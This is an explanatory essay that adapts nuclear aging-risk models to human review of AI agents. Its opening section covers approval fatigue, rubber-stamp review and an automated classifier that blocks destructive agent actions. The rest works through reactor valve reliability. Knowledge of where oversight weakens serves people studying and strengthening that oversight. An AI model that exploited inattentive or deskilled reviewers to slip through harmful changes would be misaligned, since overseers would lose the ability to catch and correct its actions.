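# Nuclear aging models and the decline of human oversight of AI

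## Safety barriers, risk models and the people who check AI systems

Human overseers of AI check what a system does and can correct or stop it. Examples include a programmer who reads an AI-written change before it goes live and a loan officer who can overrule an automated credit score. In safety engineering, a barrier is anything, technical or human, that stands between a triggering event and harm. Every barrier fails some of the time, and its chance of failing can change over the years. Nuclear engineers have long studied this change in pumps and valves, and they call it aging. A newer question is whether their methods can also describe human overseers who are tired, hurried or out of practice. Nobody appears to have published a full nuclear aging model of AI oversight.

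The nuclear methods belong to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the frequencies of triggering events with the failure probabilities of safeguards to estimate how often harm occurs. Many countries call it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) treat the two names as equivalent in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They date the framework to 1967 and its first comprehensive use on nuclear plants to the commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. They also insist that a PRA does not predict the future. For example, a model of two dice can help a gambler by showing that seven is the most likely total, but it can't show that the next roll will be a seven.

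### A small event tree

The basic tool is the event tree. According to the NRC's *Event tree* glossary entry, the diagram starts from a triggering event (an "initiating event") and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works, until every path ends in safe recovery or damage.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, make changes to its software. All the numbers here are invented. Ten times a year the agent writes a change that would delete customer records. An automated check examines each change first and misses one bad change in ten. A human reviewer then reads whatever the check lets through, and misses one bad change in five. Harm occurs only on the path where both barriers fail:

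harm frequency = event frequency × failure probability of the check × failure probability of the reviewer

= 10 per year × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 per year

The company should expect to lose records about once in five years.

Reactor analysts do the same thing on a much larger scale. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives the example of a triggering event in which a pipe that carries cooling water to the core breaks. Analysts work out which combinations of failures, say a pump and a valve, would turn the break into an accident, calculate the likelihood of each combination, and add up the likelihoods of all the sequences that lead to the same outcome. To get the failure probability of a safety system, they draw a fault tree, a diagram of the part failures that could disable the system. When the outcome is damage to the reactor core, the sum is the core damage frequency (CDF),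 the expected number of core damage events per year of reactor operation.

The multiplication is valid only if the reviewer's 0.2 is the chance of missing a bad change that the check has already missed, and those changes may well be the hardest to spot. If a misleading comment in the code causes both the check and the reviewer to miss a bad change, the second barrier adds almost no protection. At worst, the company loses records once a year instead of once every five years. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason a common-cause failure, which is one kind of dependent failure. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), past assessments often found dependent failures among the dominant contributors to core damage frequency.

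These trees already include human actions. Siu and colleagues credit the 1975 study with showing how much human error and common-cause failure matter to reactor risk. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of PRA that estimates the probability of human error in specified tasks. Under the IAEA guide, a branch of an event tree may represent a required operator action, and the analyst sets the error probability based on the operator's stress, training, procedures and available time. Some errors precede the emergency, perhaps by months, as when a technician disables a safeguard by leaving a valve in the wrong position after a test.

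### Standby and constant use

Unavailability is the probability that a safeguard will not work when it is needed. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary* uses the word more narrowly, only for a standby system that is out of service when the demand comes, for example because a crew is maintaining it. The broad sense also includes two problems that the laboratory lists separately. A standby failure is an existing fault that goes undiscovered until the equipment is needed. A failure on demand occurs at the moment of demand, in equipment that had seemed ready. The difference matters for testing because, according to the laboratory, a successful test after maintenance can show that no hidden fault is present but gives no information about the chance of a failure on a later demand.

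An emergency valve is a standby safeguard. It may stay shut for a year, and if it jams in March, nobody knows until a test or an emergency. Other safeguards act continuously. The engineering standard IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, treats the two kinds separately. Extracts in Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* give examples of both. A chemical plant's protection system responds only when the plant's controls fail, while fly-by-wire flight control acts continuously, so a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless something else intervenes. According to Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation*, a system counts as low-demand if the demands on it come at most once a year and at most twice as often as its proof tests. Engineers rate such a system by its chance of failing when called on, and rate one with more frequent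 demands by its dangerous failures per hour.

A reviewer who approves fifty software changes a day can still fall into the standard's low-demand category, because the reviewer is there to catch bad changes and only those count as demands. In the invented company, the automated check stops nine of the ten bad changes each year, so about one a year reaches the reviewer. The standard's upper limit for low-demand equipment is one demand a year.

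A pilot notices when flight controls fail, but a reviewer's lapse is hard to detect. A reviewer who has stopped reading still clicks "approve", and because nearly every change is harmless, the record looks the same as a careful colleague's. Human checkers wear down with constant use and, like a standby valve, can fail unnoticed. IEC 61508 was not written about people, and engineers have not agreed on extending its categories to them. The comparison still shows why watching a reviewer work tells an employer so little about whether that reviewer would stop a harmful change.

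### What the overseers do

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 14 Human oversight*, overseers of a high-risk AI system should be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation to detect anomalies. They should also be able to interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss problems it does not flag. Article 14 lists these abilities without giving a failure probability for any of them.

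In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. By these definitions, a person who approves each command as it comes is exercising control. The distinction is useful because it separates people who can still prevent a harm from people who can only find it afterwards. The law's broader definition, which counts all of this as oversight, is more convenient for comparing barriers.

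In practice, the work consists of five tasks. The right-hand column below sorts them using the engineers' distinction, which Manheim and Homewood did not apply themselves.

| Task | What the person does | Constant use or standby |
|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | Allows or refuses each step before an AI agent takes it | Constant use |
| Reviewing output | Reads code, text or a recommendation before anyone relies on it | Constant use |
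| Watching alerts | Steps in when an automated monitor flags something odd | Standby, unless alerts come all day |
| Auditing | Searches logs and past decisions for errors | Constant use if routine; standby if only an incident prompts it |
| Taking over or shutting down | Does the job by hand, or halts the system | Standby |

Auditing fits least well as a safety barrier. An auditor usually arrives too late to stop the harm, and contributes mostly by finding that another barrier has stopped working. Manheim and Homewood point out that even this requires a procedure that can identify what happened. They are more critical of some of the approval work at the top of the table, arguing that a human provides only a veneer of oversight when the designers have already fixed the decision and approval is a formality.

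Jobs also move from one row to another. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default before running a command or modifying a file. Users approved 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex. But most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, and the approval rate alone can't show whether users acted on reflex or sound judgment.

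In August 2026 Anthropic replaced approval prompts with an automated classifier as the default for several of its plans. The classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

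Many users had moved the same way without being told to. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by the company in which experienced users let the agent run for long stretches instead of approving each step, but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. These users are now on standby, and the decisions left to them are likely to be difficult ones, which they must make without having followed each step.

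### Why the barrier might weaken

People who study or build these systems suspect three causes of decline. The first is repetition, which dulls attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", and in the company's trial with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17 percent of planted dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. The second is pressure to save time, because careful checking is slow. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes review of every command as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The third is deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task unaided because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. The blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) traces this idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's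 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*.

Fatigue from use, cost pressure and deskilling develop over different periods. Fatigue can set in within an afternoon and may lift after a night's sleep. Cost pressure follows budgets and deadlines, and deskilling presumably takes months or years. Repetition is mainly a danger to people who approve and review all day, while lack of practice affects those who wait to take over, so a company that moves its staff from constant approval to standby may reduce fatigue but worsen deskilling. Anyone who says that oversight "ages" has to decide whether to measure age in hours on shift, prompts answered, or years since the person last did the job unaided.

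The invented company's estimate of one loss in five years uses a static barrier value, a failure probability that stays constant over time. Here, the reviewer misses one bad change in five every year. If the miss rate instead climbs gradually to four in five over three years, expected losses rise from 0.2 to 0.8 a year, or one about every fifteen months. The company would still have its reviewer and sign-off procedure, so an auditor who only checked that somebody had approved each change would find nothing wrong.

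A rise in the reviewer's failure probability has to be distinguished from a rise in the number of bad changes. If the agent writes ten times as many bad changes because it does ten times as much work, losses also rise tenfold, even though neither the agent nor the reviewer has become worse at the job. A safer agent would reduce losses, and could hide a decline in the reviewer for years. The only questions here are what changes if the reviewer's failure probability rises over time, and whether anyone can model that rise well enough to act on it.

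Nuclear analysts have equations for components whose failure rates rise with age and fall after maintenance. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have already applied PRA to AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They want failure probabilities that vary with time, but to account for changes in the AI system rather than in the person checking it.

There are three views on how to handle the decline in human overseers' performance. The first is to treat it as aging, estimate its rate, and schedule training, rest and tests the way a plant schedules maintenance. The second is to stop forecasting and set a skill floor, a minimum unaided detection performance that overseers must demonstrate at all times, whatever the expected average loss. The third is that overseers should not be compared to components at all, because people adapt to their tools, their incentives and one another,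 and a curve fitted to last year's reviewers may not apply to next year's.

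## How nuclear analysts model aging, testing and maintenance

Nuclear analysts model aging components with aging PRA, also called aging PSA, in which failure rates change with age, testing and maintenance. Martón, Sánchez and Martorell (2015), in *Ageing PSA incorporating effectiveness of maintenance and testing*, set out a fairly complete version for plants near the end of their design life and applied it to a single valve.

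### From a constant failure rate to a rising one

An ordinary PRA gives a standby component a constant failure rate, λ0. In any given hour a working valve has the same small chance of failing, whether it is new or thirty years old. Suppose the rate is 10 failures per million hours and a crew tests the valve every 2,160 hours, or about three months. A failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. With T as the test interval, the valve's average unavailability is

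u = ½ × λ0 × T = ½ × 0.00001 × 2,160 ≈ 0.011

The valve would fail about one demand in ninety. (The formula is an approximation that works as long as the answer is small.)

Nuclear analysts know that old valves fail more often than this suggests. Many countries require plants to update their PRA regularly with recent failure data, which indirectly accounts for some aging, as Martón and colleagues acknowledge. But an update can't separate the effect of wear from the effect of the crew's work, so it can't show what would happen if the crew came half as often.

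The simplest remedy is to let the failure rate rise in a straight line:

λ = λ0 + αw

Here w is the component's effective age, the age that matches its current condition after crediting maintenance. The aging factor α is how much the failure rate rises per hour of effective age. Without maintenance, effective age equals calendar age.

Analysts use the straight line mostly for convenience. Vrbanic, Szikszai and Basic (2014) also used it in *Incorporating Ageing Effects into PSA Applications*, a whole-plant study for Canada's nuclear regulator, though they saw no physical basis for preferring it to the usual alternatives, an exponential or a Weibull curve for the rate. They cite earlier work in which all three shapes gave very similar results for the years with plant data and a few years beyond. Further out, the curves can differ widely.

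Maintenance lowers w. Its effectiveness, ε, is the share of accumulated aging that an action removes. If a valve jams and the crew replaces only the broken part, the valve works again, but everything else in it is as worn as before. Engineers call this "as bad as old" (ε = 0). Replacing the whole valve leaves it "as good as new" (ε = 1). Preventive maintenance on a valve that still works falls in between. A test by itself leaves the valve's age unchanged, because it only shows whether the valve works.

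### Two models of imperfect maintenance

A crew that "removes 60 percent of the aging" could be doing either of two different things. For example, the crew might perform maintenance every 13,140 hours (18 months) with ε = 0.6.

Under the model called proportional age reduction, each action removes a share of only the age that the valve has gained since the last action. The valve ages 13,140 hours, the crew takes off 60 percent, and 5,256 hours remain. Over the next 18 months the valve gains another 13,140 hours. The crew removes 60 percent of those and never touches the earlier leftovers, so the valve now carries 10,512 hours. If M is the maintenance interval and t is the time of the latest action, the average effective age until the next action is

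mean effective age = M/2 + (1 − ε)t

The first term is the average age gained since the latest action. The second is the pile of leftovers, and it grows without limit.

Under proportional age setback, each action removes a share of all the age the valve has accumulated. The second visit therefore removes 60 percent of what the first visit left behind, the third visit removes 60 percent of what remains of that, and so on. Immediately after an action, the remaining age is the sum M(1 − ε) + M(1 − ε)² + M(1 − ε)³ and so on, which approaches M(1 − ε)/ε. Adding the M/2 gained on average between visits gives

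mean effective age → M/2 + M(1 − ε)/ε = M(2 − ε)/(2ε)

This time the age settles. The two models agree until the second maintenance action and then part company:

| Maintenance actions so far | Years in service | Mean effective age if each action removes 60% of recent aging (hours) | Mean effective age if each action removes 60% of all aging (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6,570 | 6,570 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 11,826 | 11,826 |
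| 2 | 3 | 17,082 | 13,928 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 22,338 | 14,769 |
| 6 | 9 | 38,106 | 15,294 |
| Limit | – | none | 15,330 |

With the same crew, schedule and ε, the valve's age after nine years is about 38,100 hours under one model and about 15,300 under the other. The right model depends on whether later maintenance can remove the aging that earlier maintenance left behind. If the seals account for 60 percent of the aging and a corroding valve body for the rest, and the crew only ever changes seals, the aging from corrosion keeps accumulating. If the aging comes from a deposit and each cleaning removes 60 percent of it, the valve's age levels off. Martón and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst, who has to consider the component, how it fails and the type of maintenance. They used proportional age reduction for their own valve, as Vrbanic and colleagues did for their whole plant.

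### What a test can find

Tests are imperfect too. Test efficiency, η, is the share of hidden failures that a test can reveal. Crews typically test a safety valve in two ways. They check it every few months while the reactor is running. When the reactor shuts down for refueling, every 12 to 24 months, they can run the valve under conditions close to those of a real emergency. The efficiency of this second test, η_R, is close to 1.

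Failures therefore fall into three groups, each with its own contribution to unavailability. In the table, λ is the failure rate at the valve's mean effective age, T is the interval between routine tests, R is the interval between refuelings, and L is the time until somebody replaces the valve, which may be the life of the plant.

| When the crew finds the failure | Share of failures | Contribution to unavailability |
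|---|---|---|
| At the next routine test | η | ½ × ηλ × T |
| Only at refueling | (1 − η)η_R | ½ × (1 − η)η_R λ × R |
| Never, until replacement | (1 − η)(1 − η_R) | ½ × (1 − η)(1 − η_R)λ × L |

The same half-interval rule applies, but failures that are harder to find stay undetected longer. Martón and colleagues also include a fixed probability that the valve fails on demand, regardless of its condition.

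For their valve, they assumed a routine test every 2,160 hours with an efficiency of 0.6, and a perfect test at refueling, every 13,140 hours. Leaving λ aside, the failures that the routine test can find contribute ½ × 0.6 × 2,160 = 648 hours. The 40 percent that it can't find contribute ½ × 0.4 × 13,140 = 2,628 hours, which is 80 percent of the total. The average failure therefore stays hidden for 3,276 hours, or four and a half months, although the crew tests the valve every three months.

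The third group can add even more to the average. Suppose the refueling test catches 95 percent of the failures that reach it, and the valve stays in place for forty years. Then only 2 percent of all failures remain hidden until the end of the forty years, but they add ½ × 0.02 × 350,400 = 3,504 hours to the average, more than the other two groups together.

### The harm that tests and maintenance do

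Testing and maintenance can also do harm, so the crew shouldn't do them constantly. A valve under test may be out of service when an emergency comes, repeated tests wear parts out, and a mistake during a test can upset the plant. Martón and colleagues discuss all three problems, but their equations quantify only the downtime. If a test every T hours takes the valve out of service for τ hours, testing adds τ/T to its unavailability. Maintenance that takes σ hours every M hours adds σ/M. Repairs and replacement add similar terms. Tests done during refueling add nothing, because the reactor isn't running.

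These terms pull against the benefits. Taking just the routine test, its two contributions are ½ηλT, which shrinks as tests become more frequent, and τ/T, which grows. The sum is lowest when

T = √(2τ / ηλ)

With a failure rate of 10 per million hours, an efficiency of 0.6 and a test that takes one hour, the best interval is about 577 hours, or 24 days. Because of the square root, the schedule responds slowly to aging, and the failure rate has to quadruple before the best interval halves.

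When two valves back each other up, the crew can also lower the risk without testing more often, by staggering the tests, as Martón and colleagues point out. If the crew tests both valves on the same day, both are least reliable at the same time, just before the next test. For two valves that fail independently at a constant rate, testing them half an interval apart reduces the average probability that both have failed by three-eighths.

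### From one valve to the plant

A higher unavailability matters only as much as the component does. The Birnbaum importance of a component, B, is the core damage frequency with the component out of action minus the frequency with the component certain to work. Since core damage frequency rises in a straight line with the unavailability of any single component, the effect of aging is

ΔCDF = B × Δu

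where Δu is the change in unavailability over the period. For the reviewer in the invented software company, B is 10 bad changes a year × 0.1 = 1 loss per year, so a rise of 0.6 in the miss rate adds 0.6 losses a year.

Martón and colleagues describe two ways to bring the change into a full plant model, both drawn from *Approaches for age-dependent probabilistic safety assessments* (1992). The first is to run the ordinary PRA several times with successively higher constant rates. This is easy, but it doesn't track the age of each component, so it can't show the effect of a maintenance schedule. The second, which they adopted, puts the age-dependent formulas directly into the plant model.

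The straight-line rule holds for one component at a time. When many age together, their effects multiply. *Risk-Based Maintenance Modeling* (Vesely and Rezos, 1995), a report for the NRC, shows that if poor maintenance raises every maintained component's unavailability by a factor of 1 + f, a sequence in which n of them must fail becomes (1 + f)ⁿ times as frequent. If every unavailability doubles, an accident that requires three failures becomes eight times as likely. An analyst who models the aging of one valve at a time and adds up the results will miss this multiplication.

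### The feedwater valve

The valve that Martón and colleagues chose controls the flow of auxiliary feedwater to the steam generators of a pressurized water reactor. It is normally open, and they chose it because its failure to stay open is among the largest contributors to core damage frequency in the plant's existing PRA. The total frequency in that PRA is 9.4 core damage events per million years of operation. They estimated how much the valve's aging would add to that frequency over the last ten years of the plant's design life.

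| Assumptions | Added core damage events per million years |
|---|---|
| Aging only; a perfect test every 4,616 hours | 3.35 |
| The same, with maintenance every 13,140 hours (ε = 0.6) | 1.20 |
| The same maintenance, with imperfect routine tests every 2,160 hours (η = 0.6) and a perfect test at refueling | 1.76 |
| As in the row above, but maintenance about three times as often | 1.08 |
| As in the 1.76 case, but better maintenance (ε = 0.9) | 0.453 |
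| As in the 1.76 case, but routine tests three times as often | 1.51 |
| As in the 1.76 case, but better routine tests (η = 0.9) | 0.820 |

In the first row, the failure rate climbs by 36 per million hours over ten years (87,600 hours). Multiplying that increase by half the test interval, 2,308 hours, gives a rise in unavailability of about 0.083. Dividing the increase of 3.35 events per million years by 0.083 gives a Birnbaum importance of roughly 40 per million years.

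Ignoring maintenance overstated the effect of aging nearly threefold, and assuming that tests were perfect understated it by about a third. The last four rows compare doing a job more often with doing it better. Better maintenance cut the added risk by 74 percent, compared with 39 percent for more frequent maintenance. Better tests cut it by 53 percent, compared with 14 percent for more frequent tests. Only better maintenance and better tests brought the added risk below 1 per million years, a level the NRC classes as very small in its guidance on plant changes.

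Improving the test reduces hidden time more than testing more often, because most hidden time comes from failures that the test can't detect. Testing three times as often cuts the hidden time from detectable failures from 648 hours to 216 but leaves the other 2,628 hours unchanged. Raising the test's efficiency to 0.9 lets the crew find most of the previously undetectable failures within three months, and total hidden time falls from 3,276 hours to 1,629.

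The listed gain from more frequent maintenance is harder to explain. In the printed formula for effective age, the growing term (1 − ε)t doesn't contain M, so more frequent maintenance can't slow its growth. The paper's formulas reproduce every other result in the table to within about 6 percent, but for this case they give about 1.9, slightly worse than the 1.76 with less frequent maintenance. Either Martón and colleagues calculated that case differently or the table entry is wrong. If the formula is right, the advantage of quality over frequency is larger than they reported.

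Their measure, ΔCDF, also makes frequent testing look safer than it is, because it is the difference between the start and the end of the ten years. A valve that is out of service for tests one hour in every 720 is out for the same share of time at both dates, so the downtime cancels. ΔCDF therefore leaves out the constant risk that the extra tests add throughout the period.

The paper's text gives the aging factor as 4.11 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour squared, but its table of inputs has the correct value, 4.11 × 10⁻¹⁰. The factor comes from a study for the NRC by Levy, Wreathall and colleagues (1988), *Prioritization of TIRGALEX Recommended Components for Further Aging Research*, which relied on failure data and an expert panel. Vrbanic and colleagues reproduce the study's value for motor-operated valves as 3.6 failures per million hours for each year of age, which converts to 4.11 × 10⁻¹⁰. The paper's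 listed increases also don't match the differences between its listed averages for the start and end of the period. For aging only, for instance, the listed increase is 4.4 and the difference is 3.35. Separate random sampling may explain this, and quality still comes out ahead of frequency in both comparisons when the differences are used.

A larger worry is how steeply the failure rate rises with age. It starts at only about 0.04 per million hours in the study, so a rise of 36 over ten years multiplies it several hundred times. Vrbanic and colleagues, who drew on the same source among others, capped the yearly growth in the failure rate of such valves at 15 percent of its initial value, because they reasoned that staff at any operating plant would notice a faster rise and act on it. The absolute figures for the feedwater valve are therefore best treated as illustrative. The comparison between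 better and more frequent work still holds up well, because the aging factor multiplies every case equally.

### When frequency wins

Whether improving tests and maintenance helps more than doing them more often depends on why they fall short. Martón and colleagues assume that the 40 percent of failures the routine test misses will be missed every time until refueling. If instead the test could reveal any failure but had an independent 40 percent chance of missing it each time, the average failure would stay hidden for T(1/η − ½) hours, where T is the number of hours between tests and η is the chance that a test reveals the failure. More frequent testing would then help a great deal.

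In the proportional age reduction model, any aging that a maintenance visit leaves behind is permanent, whereas in the proportional age setback model, later visits can remove some of it. Under age setback, the component's age after maintenance settles at a level proportional to the maintenance interval, M. The table shows the results for the valve under both models.

| Quantity (hours) | As in the 1.76 case | About three times as often | Better work (η or ε = 0.9) |
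|---|---|---|---|
| Average time a failure stays hidden, if the test has a blind spot | 3,276 | 2,844 | 1,629 |
| Average time a failure stays hidden, if the test misses by chance | 2,520 | 840 | 1,320 |
| Effective age after about nine years, if leftovers stay for good | 38,106 | 33,264 | 14,454 |
| Settled effective age, if each visit can reach the leftovers | 15,330 | 5,040 | 8,030 |

Doing the work better helps much more than doing it more often when some failures are permanently out of its reach, but doing it more often helps more when each attempt is a new chance to catch them. An analyst who knows only that a test catches 60 percent of failures can't tell which to recommend, and neither could an employer who knows only that a reviewer catches 60 percent of bad changes.

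Levy and colleagues had built the second assumption into an earlier and simpler formula, which they used to rank components for research. If a component's failure rate rises by A per unit of time, then over an interval L between overhauls aging adds AL²/2 to its probability of failure. Multiplying by the component's importance, N, gives the added risk:

ΔR = N × A × L²/2

Analysts allowed for imperfect work by lengthening the inspection interval in the formula. If crews inspect a component every L hours, notice the aging with probability P_D, and then correct it with probability P_R, the effective interval is L/(P_D × P_R). If crews notice the aging half the time and succeed in four repairs out of five, the effective interval is 2.5L. Because the formula squares the interval, the added risk is more than six times what it would be with a perfect crew. In this version of the model, halving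 the chance of noticing the aging adds exactly as much risk as inspecting half as often.

### Counting degraded components

Analysts cannot observe a valve's effective age directly. Vesely and Rezos instead based their approach on conditions that a maintenance crew can see and record.

Vesely and Rezos began by criticizing ordinary PRA for treating a component as either working or failed. Maintenance helps mainly by correcting deterioration before it causes a failure, and a model with only two states cannot represent deterioration. The model does explicitly include downtime and the occasional botched job, so the analyst sees the drawbacks of maintenance without its benefits. The usual reply is that failure rates from real plants already reflect the maintenance those plants do. Vesely and Rezos answered that the data average out the effects of maintenance and make them hard to separate.

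The model has four states: fully operational, degraded but still working, in maintenance, and failed. The component moves between them at constant rates, and its next move depends only on its current state, which makes this a Markov model. In the long run, the component enters each state as often as it leaves it, so analysts can use the rates to calculate the share of time it spends in each.

Three fractions replace the single number ε: the shares of maintenance jobs that leave the component fully operational, degraded, or broken. A plant can estimate these fractions and the rate of degradation from its own maintenance logs. The effectiveness of a maintenance program is then how much it changes the time the component spends in each state.

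In their main example, the component fails once per million hours and degrades three times as often. One failure in ten comes without warning, and the rest pass through the degraded state first. Crews test the component monthly, and maintenance and repair each take 72 hours. For simplicity, all maintenance succeeds. Only the maintenance interval varies:

| Maintenance interval | Fully operational | Degraded but working | In maintenance | Failed |
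|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 70.0% | 0.02% | 30.0% | 0.003% |
| 3 months | 96.5% | 0.32% | 3.17% | 0.004% |
| 1 year | 97.9% | 1.29% | 0.80% | 0.005% |
| 5 years | 93.7% | 6.15% | 0.15% | 0.008% |
| 8⅓ years | 90.1% | 9.85% | 0.09% | 0.009% |

With weekly maintenance, the component spends 72 hours in the workshop for every 168 hours outside it, which gives the 30 percent. With yearly maintenance, a component that degrades waits an average of six months, or 4,380 hours, for the next visit. Multiplying that wait by the rate of three degradations per million hours gives the 1.3 percent in the table.

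Vesely and Rezos define the component's operational unavailability as the share of time it is not fully operational. This is 0.30 with weekly maintenance, falls to a minimum of 0.021 at about 12 months, and then rises again. Any interval from about 3 to 24 months keeps it within a factor of two of the minimum. If the component degrades ten times as often as it fails, the best of the intervals they tried is six months, and long neglect raises unavailability far more.

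But a degraded component still works, so an ordinary PRA counts it as available. Functional unavailability is then the sum of the last two columns, which falls with each row of the table, from 30 percent to about 0.1 percent. A manager who looked only at this figure would put maintenance off for eight years or more and see the figure improve, while the component spent a tenth of its time in poor condition. Vesely and Rezos warn that this sacrifices performance. Their example also assumes that a degraded component will work in an emergency, which plant operators would want to verify before relying on it.

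The model's main limitation is that its rates are constant. A component that has been degraded for five years is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that degraded yesterday, and a thirty-year-old component degrades no faster than a new one. Vesely and Rezos say that analysts must check this assumption for each application, and that rates which change with age need further work. The four-state model therefore leaves out the gradual aging that the linear model includes, but it uses conditions that crews can record instead of an effective age that nobody can observe. Neither model is mathematically hard, and Čepin and Volkanovski (2009), in *Consideration of ageing within probabilistic safety assessment models and results*, also found aging straightforward to include in theory. They named the lack of data as the most important problem.

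## What aging analysis has and has not achieved for reactors

In the late 1980s the NRC tried to build aging into whole-plant risk models because plant owners would soon be asking to renew their licenses. *Transmittal of Research Information Letter* (Beckjord, 1992) reproduces a 1987 memo to the agency's researchers from Harold Denton, who headed the office that regulates reactors. Denton wrote that besides how parts deteriorate, his staff needed to know how much the deterioration would endanger the public if nobody corrected it, and how much maintenance or replacement would help.

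William Vesely, who later helped develop the four-state maintenance model, led the research. The NRC's *Evaluations of core melt frequency effects due to component aging and maintenance* (1990) describes his method, which keeps the aging model separate from the PRA. For each component, analysts multiply its Birnbaum importance in the existing PRA by its increase in unavailability, without rebuilding the PRA. Vesely's team applied the method to two PRAs and found that, for given aging rates, the effect on core melt frequency depended heavily on the testing and maintenance program.

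### Ranking the parts of a plant

Beckjord, the NRC's research director, recommended the method mainly for deciding which parts deserve attention first. His example was a boiling water reactor. The added risk is an average over forty years, assuming that crews follow the test schedule in the original PRA.

| Component | Birnbaum importance (per million years) | Rise in unavailability from aging | Added core damage events per million years |
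|---|---|---|---|
| Service-water valves, failing from a shared cause | 97 | 0.29 | 28 |
| Ventilation valves, failing from a shared cause | 63 | 0.29 | 18 |
| Service-water valves B and C, each alone | 37 | 0.29 | 11 each |
| Two other ventilation valves, each alone | 25 | 0.29 | 7 each |
| Batteries, failing from a shared cause | 216 | 0.019 | 4.1 |
| Two high-pressure injection valves, each alone | 5.4 | 0.26 | 1.4 each |
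| One diesel generator, failing while running | 21 | 0.033 | 0.7 |

The top entry adds forty times as much risk as the bottom one. The order depends on how fast each component ages as well as how important it is. Losing the batteries does more damage than losing anything else on the list, but they rank seventh of the ten because they age slowly in the model.

The method can also compare maintenance programs. In Beckjord's base program, crews run the required tests and replace parts only when they fail. One alternative changes only the treatment of 14 valves in the emergency cooling system, which crews test every 6 months instead of every 18 and replace every 5 years. A second alternative also improves the monthly diesel test and replaces a few more parts after 20 years. Under the base program at a pressurized water reactor, the added risk from pumps, valves and other active parts rose in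 tall spikes and fell whenever crews replaced them. Beckjord took the spikes as a sign that crews replaced parts too rarely. He meant these programs as demonstrations and did not claim that they matched real practice.

### Two valves that age together

The most useful result concerns service-water valves B and C. Each adds about 11 core damage events per million years when it ages alone, so adding the two effects gives about 21 before rounding. But some accident sequences require both valves to fail, and for those the analyst needs a joint importance, which is 1,340 per million years for this pair. The full increase is

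ΔCDF = I₁Δq₁ + I₂Δq₂ + I₁₂Δq₁Δq₂

where I₁ and I₂ are the valves' separate importances, I₁₂ is their joint importance, and Δq₁ and Δq₂ are the rises in their unavailability. With a rise of 0.29 for each valve, the last term is 1,340 × 0.29 × 0.29, or about 113 events per million years. The total is about 134, more than six times the sum of the separate effects.

The gap arises because the valves' failure probabilities are multiplied together, as Vesely and Rezos later described. An analyst who models aging in valve B alone treats valve C as good as new. In the original PRA, each valve fails on one demand in a thousand. The next table covers only the sequences in which both valves must fail, and it treats the two failures as independent.

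| Condition of the valves | Chance that both fail | Core damage events per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has aged | 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| One has aged | 0.291 × 0.001 = 0.0003 | 0.4 |
| Both have aged | 0.291 × 0.291 = 0.085 | 113 |

Aging only one of the two valves makes these sequences look negligible. When both are aged, the pair's joint term is larger than the sum of all ten entries in the ranking (about 90). The next-largest joint term in the plant is 8.

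The valves fail independently and have only their aging in common, so common-cause failure would add to this. The figure of 113 may also be low, because 0.29 is an average over forty years. If both valves decline linearly, their worst years coincide, and the average of the product is a third higher than the product of the averages. The same arithmetic would apply to an automated check and a human reviewer if both got worse.

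### Where the aging rates came from

A rise of 0.29 in failure probability means that a valve that once failed on one demand in a thousand now fails on nearly three in ten. Such a large increase should make a reader suspicious. The main source of aging rates was a 1988 study by Levy and colleagues, which used an expert panel. Beckjord warned that the study's figures had large uncertainties and that very few of the rates came from actual plants. He advised analysts to focus on the ranking of components and on results that hold when the aging data change.

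NRC staff had already run into this problem. The draft analysis for the agency's license renewal rule took its risk figures from Levy and colleagues. In another memo Beckjord attached, Wayne Houston, an NRC division director, reported agreement that a short study could produce "better, more defensible" estimates. The final analysis used Vesely's method, which still required aging rates as input.

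Rankings are more reliable than absolute values, but they can still be wrong. If every aging rate in the example were ten times too high, correcting the rates would not change the order of the single components. But it would reduce each valve's separate effect tenfold, to 1.1 events per million years, and the valves' joint effect a hundredfold, also to 1.1, so the pair would no longer dominate the plant's aging risk. The warning about adding single effects holds in general, but how much it matters in a particular plant depends on the absolute rates, which Beckjord told analysts not to trust.

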